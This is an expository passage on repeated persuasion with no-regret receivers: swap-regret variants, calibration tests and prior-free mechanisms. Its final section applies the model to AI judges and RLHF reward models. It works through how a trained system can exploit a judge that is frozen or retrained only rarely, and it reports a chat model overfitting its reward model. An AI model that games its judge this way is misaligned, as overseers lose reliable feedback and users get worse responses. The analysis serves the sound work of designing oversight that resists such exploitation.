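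A seller that varies its scheme can do better. It divides a long game into ten equal phases and introduces a new signal in each, which it sends whenever the price is 0. When the price is 1, it sends the signal that meant a price of 0 in the previous phase. A buyer who uses multiplicative weights keeps buying on the old signal for the whole of the next phase if her value is 1/2, and for a third of it if her value is 1/4. In nine phases out of ten, the seller sells in two-thirds of the rounds when the price is 1, so it averages 0.9 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.3. This exceeds U*, even though the buyer has no swap regret on any signal at either value.

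### Regret over whole plans

Mansour and colleagues propose a stricter measure, polytope swap regret, which is based on the receiver's actions for all its types together. A plan assigns one action to each type. With two values and two actions, there are four plans: buy at both values, buy only at the higher, buy only at the lower, or never buy.

In their example, the buyer follows the plan "buy at both values" for the first two-thirds of the game and "buy only at the higher value" for the last third. The average price in the first two-thirds is 1/4, so her plan there is a best response. In the last third the price is always 1. Replacing her plan there with "never buy" would save her 1/2 whenever her value is 1/2, which is half the time. Averaged over the whole game, the saving is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12 per round, which equals the amount by which the seller beat its best fixed price.

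The general definition has to deal with receivers who randomise. If the buyer purchases with probability 1/2 at each value, she might be mixing "buy at both values" with "never buy", or mixing the other two plans. Polytope swap regret uses whichever description gives the lowest regret. Let yₜ be the sender's strategy in round t, λₜ(d) the weight on plan d, V(yₜ, d) the receiver's expected payoff from that plan, and φ a rule that replaces each plan with another. Then

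Polytope swap regret = min over λ, max over φ, of Σₜ Σ_d λₜ(d) [ V(yₜ, φ(d)) − V(yₜ, d) ],

where λ ranges over all the ways of describing the receiver's actual behaviour as mixtures of plans. If this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the sender's average payoff cannot stay above what its best fixed strategy would earn from a rational receiver. The proof sorts the game by plan, much as the single-receiver proof sorted it by action.

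A receiver can achieve this by running an ordinary no-swap-regret rule that treats each plan as an action. The method also covers persuasion. The receiver picks a plan after hearing the signal, without looking at its type, so the plan works like an ordinary action whose payoff in each state is an average over types. Lin and Chen's sorting argument therefore shows that the sender can earn no more than U* in the long run, where U* is now the most the sender could earn from a Bayesian receiver whose type it does not know. The receiver only needs to learn the state after each round, so that it can calculate what every plan would have earned.

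The drawback is that there are so many plans, about a million with four actions and ten types. By the full-feedback bound in the previous section, a receiver with payoffs between 0 and 1 would then need to hear a signal nearly six billion times to guarantee swap regret of at most 0.1 per round on that signal.

Methods that need less computation protect the receiver less. If the receiver runs a no-swap-regret rule separately for each type, the sender can earn at most what it would by knowing the type and using the best fixed strategy for each. In the two-value example this limit is 3/8, the item's whole average value, so it gives the buyer no protection. Mansour and colleagues also consider linear swap regret, which allows only replacements that are linear in the receiver's probabilities. Keeping linear swap regret low is necessary, but not sufficient, to limit the opponent to what its best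 fixed strategy earns. In one game they found by computer search, the opponent averages 0.7575 against a learner with no linear swap regret, although the opponent's best fixed strategy earns only 0.74.

### An exact measure that is hard to calculate

Mansour and colleagues left open whether a learner needs low polytope swap regret to be safe. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025) find that this depends on what the learner can see. If it sees only what each of its own actions would have earned, it needs low polytope swap regret to be safe in every game. If it knows the game and sees the opponent's strategy after each round, a weaker condition is necessary and sufficient.

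The weaker measure, profile swap regret, depends only on how often, over the whole game, each type took each action alongside each of the opponent's moves. One splits these averages into hypothetical rounds in which each side follows a fixed strategy and randomises independently of the other. One then adds up what the learner would have gained by responding optimally in each round, weighted by that round's share of the game. The regret is the smallest total that any such split gives.

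If that total is zero, the record is an average of outcomes that the opponent could have reached with fixed strategies against a rational learner, so the opponent's payoff is no higher than in the best of those outcomes. Conversely, if a learning rule allows a record with lasting profile swap regret, an opponent with suitable payoffs can exploit the rule.

Calculating profile swap regret from a record is NP-hard, even in games where the only complication is private types. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues nevertheless construct an efficient rule that keeps it low. With this rule, an opponent's total gain over T rounds is at most of order √T times a factor that grows polynomially with the size of the game, even though the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of types.

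The rule avoids the hard calculation by using a set of tests, each of which limits the average record. Some of the tests may be too strict. In each round, the learner picks a test and looks for behaviour that would pass it whatever the opponent does. If it finds some, it plays that way. If not, the opponent must have a strategy against which even the best response fails the test. A valid test would never reject a best response, so the learner discards this one and tries another. It never needs to know exactly which tests are valid.

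Persuasion appears to fit their framework, because both parties' expected payoffs are linear in the signalling scheme and linear in the receiver's response. But the efficient rule requires the learner to see the opponent's whole strategy after each round. In persuasion, that strategy is the signalling scheme, and a receiver normally sees only one state and one signal per round. Extending the result to persuasion would require showing that a record of states and signals is a good enough substitute for seeing the scheme itself.

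### Two learners who want to match the sender

Full extraction also works with several buyers. In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) design an auction for mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. It collects the full expected value of giving the item to whoever values it most. This is harder than with one buyer, because the seller must make sure that even the items given away in the early rounds go to the buyer who values them most. If every buyer uses Braverman and colleagues' improved rule, the seller can do no better than repeat the best one-round auction.

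Outside auctions, having several learners creates a problem even if none has private information. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, study a sender and two or more learners who each choose a move in every round, without signals. They call the learners jointly manipulable if the sender can earn more by varying its play than with any fixed mix of moves against the same learners. This is a weaker condition than exploitation, because the best fixed mix may earn less against these learners than it would against fully rational ones.

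In their example, the sender and two learners each choose 0 or 1. A learner earns 1 by matching the sender's move, and the sender earns 1 if the learners choose differently from each other. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's rule, with multiplicative weights as its components. They see the same moves by the sender, so they always have the same probability p of choosing 1, but they randomise independently. The sender's expected payoff is

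2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)²,

which is highest when p is exactly 1/2.

The sender can keep p there by alternating 0, 1, 0, 1. The learners' counts of the two moves then never differ by more than one, and the sender earns almost exactly 1/2 per round. If the sender flips a fair coin each round instead, one move will often be well ahead by chance. After 10,000 flips a lead of 100 is typical, which moves p to about 0.62 or 0.38 and lowers the chance that the learners disagree to about 0.47.

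A longer game does not help the coin-flipper. The typical lead grows in proportion to √T, while the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/√T, so the effect on p stays the same size. By a rough calculation, the coin-flipper's average payoff is about 0.485. Collina and colleagues prove a much smaller difference, about six millionths of a point per round, but show that it does not vanish however long the game runs.

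Each learner matches the sender half the time in either case and would do no better by replacing every 0 or every 1 with another move, so neither has swap regret. The manipulation doesn't lower their payoffs here, and it doesn't earn the sender more than commitment could. Two rational receivers who knew the sender was flipping a coin would be indifferent between their moves. If they broke ties in the sender's favour, one would always choose 0 and the other always 1, and the sender would earn 1.

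### What it takes to remove the incentive

If the learners could share private random numbers, they could act as a single player with no swap regret, which would solve the problem. But Collina and colleagues have in mind competing sellers in an online marketplace, who may not trust one another, and regulators restrict what information they can exchange. Their learners therefore have to randomise independently.

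The solution uses Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The learners aim to keep average play close to a target set. This set contains every outcome in which the sender uses a fixed mix of moves and the learners play a Nash equilibrium given that mix, as well as all averages of such outcomes.

1. The learners keep a running record of the difference between actual play and the target outcomes they chose in earlier rounds.
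2. They set up an imaginary game in which their own payoffs are the real ones, but the sender earns more from outcomes that have occurred too often compared with the targets.
3. They compute a Nash equilibrium of this game, using an agreed rule to choose if there are several, and each learner plays its own part.
4. The equilibrium becomes the target for this round. The imaginary sender has already chosen the mix that would increase the excess most, so no move by the real sender can do worse.

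After T rounds, average play is within √(2/T) of the target set, or within 0.01 after 20,000 rounds. A further step lets a sender who never changes its mix obtain any outcome in the set. During an opening phase, the learners infer which outcome the sender wants from how often the sender makes a particular move. They then play their part in that outcome for as long as the sender's moves are consistent with it.

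Each learner still has no swap regret, and the sender no longer gains by varying its play. Even so, the sender can earn more than before. In the matching game, it can now flip a coin and have the learners disagree every time, which raises its payoff from 1/2 to 1. Collina and colleagues value the result mainly for its simplicity, because the learners can expect to face a fixed strategy instead of one designed to steer them.

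The method requires the learners to know one another's payoffs, see every move the sender makes and follow the same procedure. In an extended version, each learner compares its payoffs with what it should earn if the others follow the procedure. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the learner switches permanently to Blum and Mansour's rule for bandit feedback, which still protects it when another learner defects.

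The learners must also compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and Collina and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this difficulty in general. In their proof, the learners play an arbitrary two-player game, and the sender's moves do not affect the learners. The sender can either pass and earn nothing, or name a learner and an alternative action and earn whatever that learner would have gained by switching to it.

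The sender sees the learners' probabilities and can pick a profitable move unless they are at a Nash equilibrium, where no switch would help them. Learners who hold the sender's average payoff close to zero must therefore be near an equilibrium in most rounds, and anyone could find an approximate equilibrium by simulating them and picking a round at random. An efficient learning rule that kept the sender's payoff this low in every game would thus compute Nash equilibria efficiently, which computer scientists believe is impossible. This obstacle applies to large games in which the learners' payoffs depend on one another, and it need not matter when there are only a few actions.

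### Several receivers in a persuasion problem

Signals change the matching game because the sender can tell each receiver something different. Suppose the receivers want to match a state that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 98% of rounds, the sender tells one receiver the truth and the other the opposite, choosing at random who gets which. In the remaining 2%, it tells both receivers the truth. Each receiver's signal is right 51% of the time, so the receiver learns to follow it. The two then disagree in 98% of rounds, and the sender has almost nothing to gain by varying its scheme.

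Lin and Chen's sorting argument also extends to several receivers if the sender can signal to each one privately. One sorts the rounds by all the receivers' signals and actions, and treats each receiver's own signal and action as a private recommendation in a hypothetical one-round game. If no receiver has swap regret, following the recommendations is an equilibrium. In the long run, the sender therefore cannot earn more than it would from its best fixed scheme with private signals if the receivers played the equilibrium best for the sender.

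A sender who can make only public announcements may be unable to reach this ceiling. The hypothetical scheme gives each receiver a separate recommendation, which such a sender cannot do in a single round. The sender might still get the same effect by varying its announcements over time, and the sorting argument does not rule this out.

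## Persuasion when the receiver has no prior

In most of the results so far, the state is drawn from the same prior in every round, so a receiver who does not know the prior can learn it. Markets, weather and new drugs may follow no fixed distribution, or one that the receiver cannot describe. The receiver can still check whether the sender's past statements came true. Jain and Perchet study a receiver who believes a forecaster only as long as its past forecasts match what happened. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, remove the prior for the sender as well, and ask how well the sender can do when the states may come in any order.

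### A test of the forecaster's record

In Jain and Perchet's game, the sender's signal is a forecast, such as "80% chance of rain". The receiver compares past forecasts with past weather. If the record is good enough, it trusts today's forecast and chooses the best action for those probabilities. If not, it ignores the forecast and the sender incurs a penalty for that day. Everyone then sees the weather.

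A record of T days passes if

Σ_f (N_f / T) × ‖w_f − f‖ ≤ ε_T.

The sum runs over all the forecasts the sender has used. N_f is the number of days with forecast f, w_f lists the fraction of those days on which each state occurred, and ‖w_f − f‖ is the straight-line distance between these fractions and the forecast probabilities. The tolerance ε_T shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer.

Jain and Perchet illustrate the test with the weather from the earlier forecasting game, where an honest forecaster says 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. The table compares three forecasters over ten days.

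| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain | dry | dry | dry | dry | dry | rain | rain | rain | rain |
| Truthful | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Vague | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Extreme | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

It rained on four of the five days when the truthful forecaster said 80%, and on one of the five when it said 20%. It rained on three of the vague forecaster's five 60% days and two of its five 40% days. Both forecasters pass with no error. The extreme forecaster said 100% on five days, and one of them was dry. Its error is about 0.28, so it fails if the tolerance is 0.1.

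The test therefore detects overconfidence but not vagueness. It would also detect the forecaster who swapped "low" and "high" halfway through the game, because the frequency of rain after each forecast would soon differ from the announced number.

### What a calibrated sender can earn

The vague forecaster can keep up its record indefinitely by giving the same forecast on days with different chances of rain. Suppose the true chance is 80% on two-thirds of the days when it says 60%, and 20% on the other third. The average chance on those days is then 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which matches the forecast.

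Jain and Perchet prove that a sender can do no more than this kind of blending and still pass the test. In the long run, a passing sender's forecasts must be a mean-preserving contraction of the truthful ones. The sender may pool days with different true chances of rain and announce the pool's average, but the forecasts must still average to the overall frequency of rain. Pooling 20% days with 80% days always gives an average between 20% and 80%, so the sender can't claim more certainty than it has.

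The same constraint applies to a sender who commits to a signalling scheme in an ordinary persuasion problem where the state is each day's true chance of rain and the prior is the frequency of each chance. So the most the sender can earn in the long run equals the persuasion value of that problem. The sender can earn this by working out the best scheme once and applying it separately each day. The sender isn't bound to the scheme, but departing from it would damage its record.

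If the prosecutor from the courtroom example had to state a probability of guilt for each defendant, then out of every 100 he would say "50%" for the 30 guilty ones and 30 of the innocent ones, and "0%" for the other 40. The judge, breaking ties in his favour, would convict the 60 defendants given "50%". A judge who relied on her own count of past cases, as in an earlier section, would acquit about half of those 60. The prosecutor avoids this loss under the calibration test because the judge acts on the probability he announces and uses his record only to decide whether to trust him.

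A sender might still sometimes fail on purpose to get a more favourable mix of states on the days when it passes. Jain and Perchet rule this out by assuming a heavy penalty. Their condition would require each failed day to leave the prosecutor more than 3.4 convictions worse off than if he had won none. A judge who only acquits when she distrusts him imposes no such penalty. She doesn't need to in this example, because she convicts only on forecasts of at least 50%, and a calibrated record can have forecasts that high in at most 60 of every 100 cases.

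The tolerance is harder to justify. If it shrinks too fast, honest forecasters fail by bad luck. After a single day, an honest forecast of 80% is always off by at least 0.28. Jain and Perchet prove that a suitable sequence of tolerances exists whenever the states follow a stable long-run pattern, but the right sequence depends on the pattern, so a receiver who knew nothing about the weather would not know how strict to be.

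### A platform that profits from vagueness

Jain and Perchet apply their theorem to a financial platform that forecasts each day whether a market will be high or low. The market has a 95% chance of staying as it was the day before, so the truthful forecasts for a high market are 5% and 95%.

The platform wants a reputation for precision, but it also wants people to spend time on its site. They spend more time there after a vague forecast, because they go on researching until they are 95% sure one way or the other. If f is the forecast and engagement has a weight of 1, the platform's payoff for forecasts between 5% and 95% is

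2.65 − (2f − 1) ln(f / (1 − f)) + κ(f − 0.5)².

The last term is the value of precision, and κ is its weight. Jain and Perchet do not give the weights used in their example, but κ = 12.8 reproduces their answer of announcing 15% and 85%.

| Forecasts | Engagement | Reputation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 2.65 | 0 | 2.65 |
| 15% and 85% | 1.44 | 1.57 | 3.00 |
| 5% and 95% (truthful) | 0 | 2.59 | 2.59 |

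When the true chance is 5%, the platform says 15% with probability 8/9 and 85% with probability 1/9. When the true chance is 95%, it swaps these probabilities. The average true chance on days when it says 15% is then 8/9 × 0.05 + 1/9 × 0.95 = 0.15, so its forecasts are calibrated.

Someone who relied on these forecasts alone would be right about the market on 85% of days instead of 95%. The calibration test would not detect that the platform had withheld information, but a user who compared each day's market with the previous day's would find that sharper forecasts were possible. Calibration does prevent the platform from overstating its certainty. At these weights, it would earn 3.2 if people believed forecasts of 0% and 100%, but it does not know enough to make such forecasts accurately.

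### Forecasting without knowing anything

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about how the states arise can still produce calibrated forecasts, even if an opponent picks the states to prevent it. A good record is therefore not evidence that the sender knows how the states arise. Jain and Perchet study what payoff a sender without this knowledge can get.

If the states follow a stable random process in which each state depends only on the last few, an ignorant sender can guarantee itself roughly what it would get by giving no information. For the platform, that is 2.65 a day, the amount it would earn by announcing 50% every day. An informed platform earns 3.00, so if an ignorant one would get no more than the guaranteed 2.65, knowing the market is worth at least 0.35 a day.

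The guarantee is lower if an opponent chooses the states. The opponent might make the market high on 95% of days for a long stretch and then on 5% of days for another, so that a calibrated forecaster has to change its forecasts to match. The sender can then secure only what it would earn in ordinary persuasion if an opponent picked the signalling scheme. For the platform, this is about 2.59 if the market is high on half the days overall.

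### Why following calibrated forecasts leaves no regret

A receiver who follows calibrated forecasts has no regret, even though vague forecasters can pass the test. On the days when the platform forecasts a 15% chance of a high market, the market is high about 15% of the time, so the best action for a 15% chance is also the best fixed action for those days. The same holds for every other forecast.

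The receiver has no swap regret either. It always takes the same action after the same forecast, so replacing an action after a given forecast means choosing a different fixed response. This agrees with the earlier finding that a sender cannot earn more than the persuasion value from a receiver without swap regret. That limit isn't guaranteed for a mean-based receiver who hears the same forecasts but responds to its own running totals.

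Having no regret only means that the receiver made good use of the forecasts it got. In the weather game with four actions, the receiver earns 6.4 a day from truthful forecasts of 20% and 80% and 5.4 a day from calibrated forecasts of 40% and 60%, with no regret in either case. Jain and Perchet leave open which tests, if any, would make telling the truth the sender's best policy.

### Reputation, coarse records and quotas

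Economists have other explanations of how repetition can replace commitment. In reputation models, the receiver initially believes that the sender may be a type that always follows a fixed strategy, and a patient sender gains by imitating that type. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) summarises Fudenberg and Levine's classic lower bound on what such a player earns against a series of short-lived opponents who see the whole history. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) finds a class of games in which the player gets at least its commitment payoff however little its opponents remember. But according to work cited in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026), reputation is in general an imperfect substitute for commitment. Best and Quigley rely instead on coarse records, which give receivers only a rough summary of past states. Another approach is a quota,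 which limits how often the sender may use each signal. If the prosecutor must call exactly 60 of every 100 defendants guilty, he has no reason to pick a different 60, because all convictions are worth the same to him. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) develops a similar idea for a sender whose deviations go unnoticed as long as the overall frequency of each message stays the same. The calibration test needs neither an initial belief about the sender nor a limit on its signals, but the receiver has to see the state after every round and the sender has to state probabilities.

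### A drug company and a regulator

Camara and colleagues' main example is a drug company that wants a regulator to approve its drugs. The company designs a clinical trial for each drug. The trial design is the signalling scheme, and the trial's result is the signal. The regulator earns 1 for approving a good drug or rejecting a bad one. The company earns 1 for every approval.

Suppose one third of drugs are good and both sides know it. Without a trial, the regulator rejects everything. A perfectly accurate trial gets the good third approved. The company's best trial recommends approval for every good drug and half of the bad ones. Out of 300 drugs, it recommends 100 good and 100 bad ones, and the regulator, who is indifferent, approves all 200, so the persuasion value is 2/3.

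In the repeated version, nobody knows what share of drugs will be good, and there may be no stable share. The regulator sees the design of each trial before she responds, so the company commits to a design, but only for one drug at a time. Both sides learn each drug's true quality afterwards, even if the regulator rejected it. This assumption is generous, since the quality of a drug that never reaches patients may stay unknown.

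The company wants to do about as well as if it had used the best single trial design throughout. This comparison accounts for how the regulator would have behaved under that design, so it is more demanding than the receiver's regret in earlier sections, which holds the other side's behaviour fixed.

### An informed regulator who uses her knowledge selectively

No company can meet this goal against every no-regret regulator. Camara and colleagues prove this using a regulator who has information that she does not consistently use.

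Suppose the regulator can tell good drugs from bad ones without any trial. She may have data the company lacks, have spotted a pattern, or be lucky. The model allows all of these because it assumes nothing about the sequence of drugs. She sorts trial designs into two groups, A and B, each of which includes designs very close to the best one. If the company's first trial is from group A and the first drug turns out good, or the trial is from group B and the drug turns out bad, she approves exactly the good drugs from then on. Otherwise, she forgets what she knows and follows the trials.

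The receiver has no regret in either case. She is always right when she uses her knowledge, and when she follows the trials, she does as well as any fixed response to them could. She also has no swap regret.

If the company picks its first trial from the wrong group, it will get 100 approvals in every 300 drugs instead of 200, permanently. It has to choose before anyone knows the first drug's quality, and whichever group it picks from, there is a sequence of drugs for which the other was right. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem, because for at least one of the two possible qualities of the first drug, the company would choose wrongly with probability at least one half.

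The regulator can guarantee no regret on every possible sequence of drugs by switching to an ordinary no-regret rule as soon as a drug's quality differs from what she expected.

### Counterfactual internal regret

Camara and colleagues compare an informed regulator to the hare in the fable, who can run in circles and still finish within a time limit set for the tortoise. Preventing this requires a shorter limit, suited to the hare. But the company does not know what the regulator knows, so it cannot tell what limit would suit the regulator.

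Their solution is to infer her knowledge from what she would have done in other circumstances. Write pₜ for the trial in round t, yₜ for the drug's quality, rₜ for the regulator's response to the possible results, and U for her payoff. Her counterfactual internal regret is

max over plans h of (1/T) Σₜ [ U(h(Iₜ), pₜ, yₜ) − U(rₜ, pₜ, yₜ) ].

The plan h can depend on Iₜ, which contains the trial, her actual response and the responses she would have given in the same round if the company had always used some other design. Without these hypothetical responses, the formula would give her ordinary swap regret for each trial.

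When the selective regulator follows the best trial, she is right about 200 of every 300 drugs, the 100 good ones she approves and the 100 bad ones she rejects. Under a design from the other group, she would have approved exactly the good drugs. Copying those decisions would have made her right about all 300, so her counterfactual internal regret is 1/3 per drug.

To keep this regret low, she must either always use her knowledge or never use it. If she always uses it, the company gets 100 approvals whatever it does, so it has no regret. If she never uses it, the company can get close to 200.

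Nobody can observe what the regulator would have done under other designs, so the company cannot check whether the regulator is of this kind. The condition is an assumption about how sensible people behave, and it replaces the usual assumption of a shared prior.

### Forecasts in place of a prior

The company's method, which Camara and colleagues call a mechanism, works as follows in each round.

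1. It forecasts the next drug's quality from the qualities of past drugs, using forecasts that are calibrated whatever the sequence.
2. It treats the forecast as if it were a prior that both sides shared, and finds the trial that does best against the worst response within ε̄ of the regulator's optimum.
3. It announces that trial, runs it, and adds the drug's true quality to its record once this is known.

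To produce the forecasts, the company treats each value on a list (0%, 5%, 10% and so on) as an action. It scores each forecast with a rule that gives the true probability the highest average score. It chooses among the forecasts with Blum and Mansour's rule, which guarantees no swap regret. If only 50% of the drugs were good when it said 70%, it would have scored better by saying 50% each of those times, so it would have swap regret. Low swap regret therefore implies good calibration.

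The company uses these forecasts to design trials, whose results influence the regulator, whereas the weather forecaster in Jain and Perchet's game uses forecasts to influence the receiver.

The second step is the same precaution the prosecutor took with a fixed scheme. If the forecast is 1/3 and ε̄ is 0.01, the same calculation gives a trial that recommends about 38% of the bad drugs instead of 50%. The company then gets at least 51% of its drugs approved.

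The mechanism ignores the regulator's past decisions, so she cannot influence future trials and has no reason to accept regret. If it responded to her decisions, she might reject a promising drug hoping to get more informative trials later, and high regret would no longer be a sign of poor judgement.

### What the guarantee is made of

If the regulator knows no more than the company does, the company's regret per round is at most of order

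ε̄ + (1/ε̄) × (counterfactual internal regret + miscalibration + rounding),

plus a small allowance for any edge in information she does have.

The first term is the loss from caution, which the company bears even if the regulator makes no mistakes. Camara and colleagues assume that this loss is at most proportional to ε̄, but also give a version of the bound without that assumption. The drug example needs the more general version because the loss there is of order √ε̄, as it was for the prosecutor. At ε̄ = 0.01, the worst case is 51% approvals instead of 67%.

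The terms in the bracket measure how far the regulator's behaviour may be from what the company planned for. She may make mistakes, the forecasts may not match the frequencies, and the company can only announce forecasts from its list. If these errors push her loss past the planned margin, the company loses at most the excess divided by ε̄. A wider margin makes the company less sensitive to such errors but increases the first term. A finer list of forecasts reduces rounding but leaves fewer drugs on which to check each forecast.

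The miscalibration term shrinks only in proportion to T^(−1/4), and the constants are large. For two states and the best choice of list, Camara and colleagues' formula guarantees only that forecasts are within about 27 percentage points of the frequencies, on average, after a million drugs. Real forecasts would probably be much closer, but the bound gives no assurance to a company with a few dozen drugs.

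If the regulator's regret also vanishes, the company does as well in the limit as if both sides had known the relevant frequencies from the start. The regulator can make her regret vanish simply by treating each forecast as the prior and responding optimally to the trial, provided the company publishes its forecasts. Her regret then falls at the same rate as the company's miscalibration.

### A regulator who knows slightly more

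The guarantee also requires that private information of little use to the regulator make little difference to the company, a condition Camara and colleagues call alignment.

Drug approval can violate this condition badly. Suppose the company is cautious and recommends all 100 good drugs but only 80 of the 200 bad ones. An uninformed regulator approves all 180. Now suppose an insider tells her about 21 of the good drugs. Of the other 159 recommended drugs, 79 are good and 80 are bad, so she rejects them all. She makes just one more correct decision than before, 221 instead of 220, but the company's approvals drop from 180 to 21. This example shows that the equivalent courtroom game does not satisfy the condition, although Camara and colleagues state that it does.

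The regulator in this example makes the best use of everything she knows, so a bound on her counterfactual internal regret does not rule out her behavior.

If the company could find out what she knows, it could make a separate forecast for each piece of her information. Camara and colleagues analyse this case mainly as an intermediate step, because it is unrealistic and the bound grows exponentially with the number of trial designs. If the company cannot find out, it must choose a trial that does well whatever she knows. In the drug example, this is the perfectly accurate trial, which gets exactly the 100 good drugs approved. The company's regret need not vanish and can be as high as 1/3 per drug, the difference between the persuasion value and the value the company gets from full disclosure.

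Camara and colleagues suspect that a sender could do better by using the receiver's past decisions to infer how much the receiver knows. But then the receiver would have a reason to pretend to know less than it does, and low regret would no longer describe sensible behaviour.

### Fewer forecasts to check and weaker assumptions

*Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) makes the method practical for problems with many states. Full calibration requires the frequencies to match every forecast the sender might announce, and the number of possible forecasts grows quickly with the number of states. With probabilities in steps of 10%, there are 92,378 possible forecasts for 10 states and about 20 million for 20 states.

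The sender doesn't need all this accuracy, because many different forecasts lead it to choose the same scheme and expect the same response. Collina and colleagues require only that the forecasts be right on average over the rounds in which each combination of scheme and expected response occurs, and over similar groups of rounds for the schemes the sender compares itself with. With 20 schemes and four possible responses, this means at most 240 conditions, however many states there are. The bound on the sender's regret then grows linearly with the number of states instead of exponentially.

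They also replace counterfactual internal regret with two other conditions. The receiver must have low swap regret for each combination of scheme and recommended response, which it can achieve by running a separate copy of Blum and Mansour's rule for each combination. It must also have no secret information, meaning that its actions must look statistically independent of the state, given the scheme and the recommendation. A receiver that always follows the sender's recommendations meets both conditions, but other receivers may meet them too.

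The second condition excludes the regulator who has an insider and approves only good drugs. Collina and colleagues prove that a weaker condition would not be enough. In a game about contracts, they construct a receiver who has low swap regret and never does much better than the best fixed use of the sender's recommendations, yet leaves the sender with lasting regret.

In return, they can drop alignment in some important cases, including persuasion with two states. The sender uses only stable schemes, under which any response other than the receiver's best one either noticeably lowers the receiver's payoff or barely lowers the sender's. The sender finds these schemes by moving the posteriors slightly away from the points where the receiver is indifferent. For drug approval, dropping alignment is their only improvement, since the number of forecasts was not a problem with two states.

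The guarantee still takes effect slowly. For persuasion with two states, the bound on the sender's regret after T rounds is roughly proportional to T^(−1/10), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. In some games no good stable scheme exists, so the sender does need an alignment condition. Collina and colleagues' condition is weaker than the original because it has to hold only for the states that occur and the way this particular receiver learns, not for every prior the two sides might have shared.

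## Which conditions hold for judges and overseers trained on feedback

AI developers often use a judge to train and supervise their systems. The judge may be a person, or a second AI model that has learned to predict people's judgements. It reads an answer, sometimes with arguments for and against, and gives a verdict or score. Training then makes the system more likely to produce what the judge rated highly. If someone later tells the judge which answers were correct, it is in much the same position as the courtroom judge.

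| Persuasion model | Judge of an AI system | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| State | Whether the answer is correct | The system may not know this itself |
| Prior | How often the system's answers are correct | It changes as the system learns |
| Signal | The answer and the arguments for it | Arguments rarely repeat |
| Action | A verdict or a score | The scores may have many levels |
| Feedback | A later check, such as a test result or an expert's opinion | The check may be wrong or never happen |
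| Learning rule | Retraining on checked cases | No general theorem guarantees low regret for a person or a large neural network |

This comparison is an analogy, so Lin and Chen's theorems do not automatically cover such judges. We can still check the theorems' conditions one at a time and work out what happens in the courtroom when one fails. The courtroom figures below are derived from the model and do not measure any real judge. They hold the share of guilty defendants fixed at 30%, although an AI system that writes its own answers can also influence how many are correct.

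### Judges that stop learning

If the judge always convicts on "guilty" and never learns, the prosecutor says "guilty" every time and wins 100% of cases instead of 60%. The judge gets 30% of verdicts right, but could have got 70% right by acquitting everyone. Her regret is 0.4 per case however long the game lasts, so theorems about no-regret receivers don't apply to her.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a language model on people's preferences, uses a judge of this kind for part of the process. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict their preferences. The developers then train the language model to score highly with the reward model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the reward model stays fixed during this last stage so that the training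 target does not change. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to its starting point, which limits how far training can push it toward responses that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Freezing the judge for a while does not always do serious harm. In an experiment in *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a frozen model's grades of research ideas were the entire reward for up to 160 training steps, with no check against actual results. The grades remained useful. But the longer the judge stays fixed, the more the system can gain.

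Suppose the courtroom judge retrains after every k cases on the true outcomes of all past cases. If at least half of the people the prosecutor has called guilty by then were guilty, she convicts whenever he says "guilty" in the next k cases. Let D be the number of innocent people he has called guilty minus the number of guilty people he has called guilty.

1. While she is convicting, each guilty person convicted lowers D by 1 and each innocent person convicted raises it by 1. The number of convictions minus the change in D is therefore twice the number of guilty people convicted, or at most 0.6 per case on average.
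2. While she is acquitting, he wins nothing and can lower D by at most 0.3 per case, so the same limit holds.
3. She starts a period of convicting only if D is zero or less. If he calls everyone guilty during that period, D rises by 0.4k.

Over T cases, ignoring chance variation, his conviction rate is therefore at most

0.6 + 0.4k/T.

If the judge never retrains, k = T and the limit is 100%. The limit is 64% with ten equal periods and 60.4% with a hundred. If the judge starts with a record in the sender's favour, for instance because she first trained on honest examples, he can use up that surplus too.

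Developers do retrain their reward models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process of updating preference data and reward models. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe developing 15 versions of a model at Meta that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After releasing each version, they collected new conversations and ratings, retrained the reward models and used them to train the next version. Four successive batches of preference data date from 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024, so the reward model went several weeks between updates.

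The chat model can overfit to the reward model between updates, which Nie and colleagues concluded had happened with version 12. On prompts from users, the reward model scored version 12's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, this win rate was only 43.7%. When Meta tried version 12 on real users, the number who engaged with it hardly changed and the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

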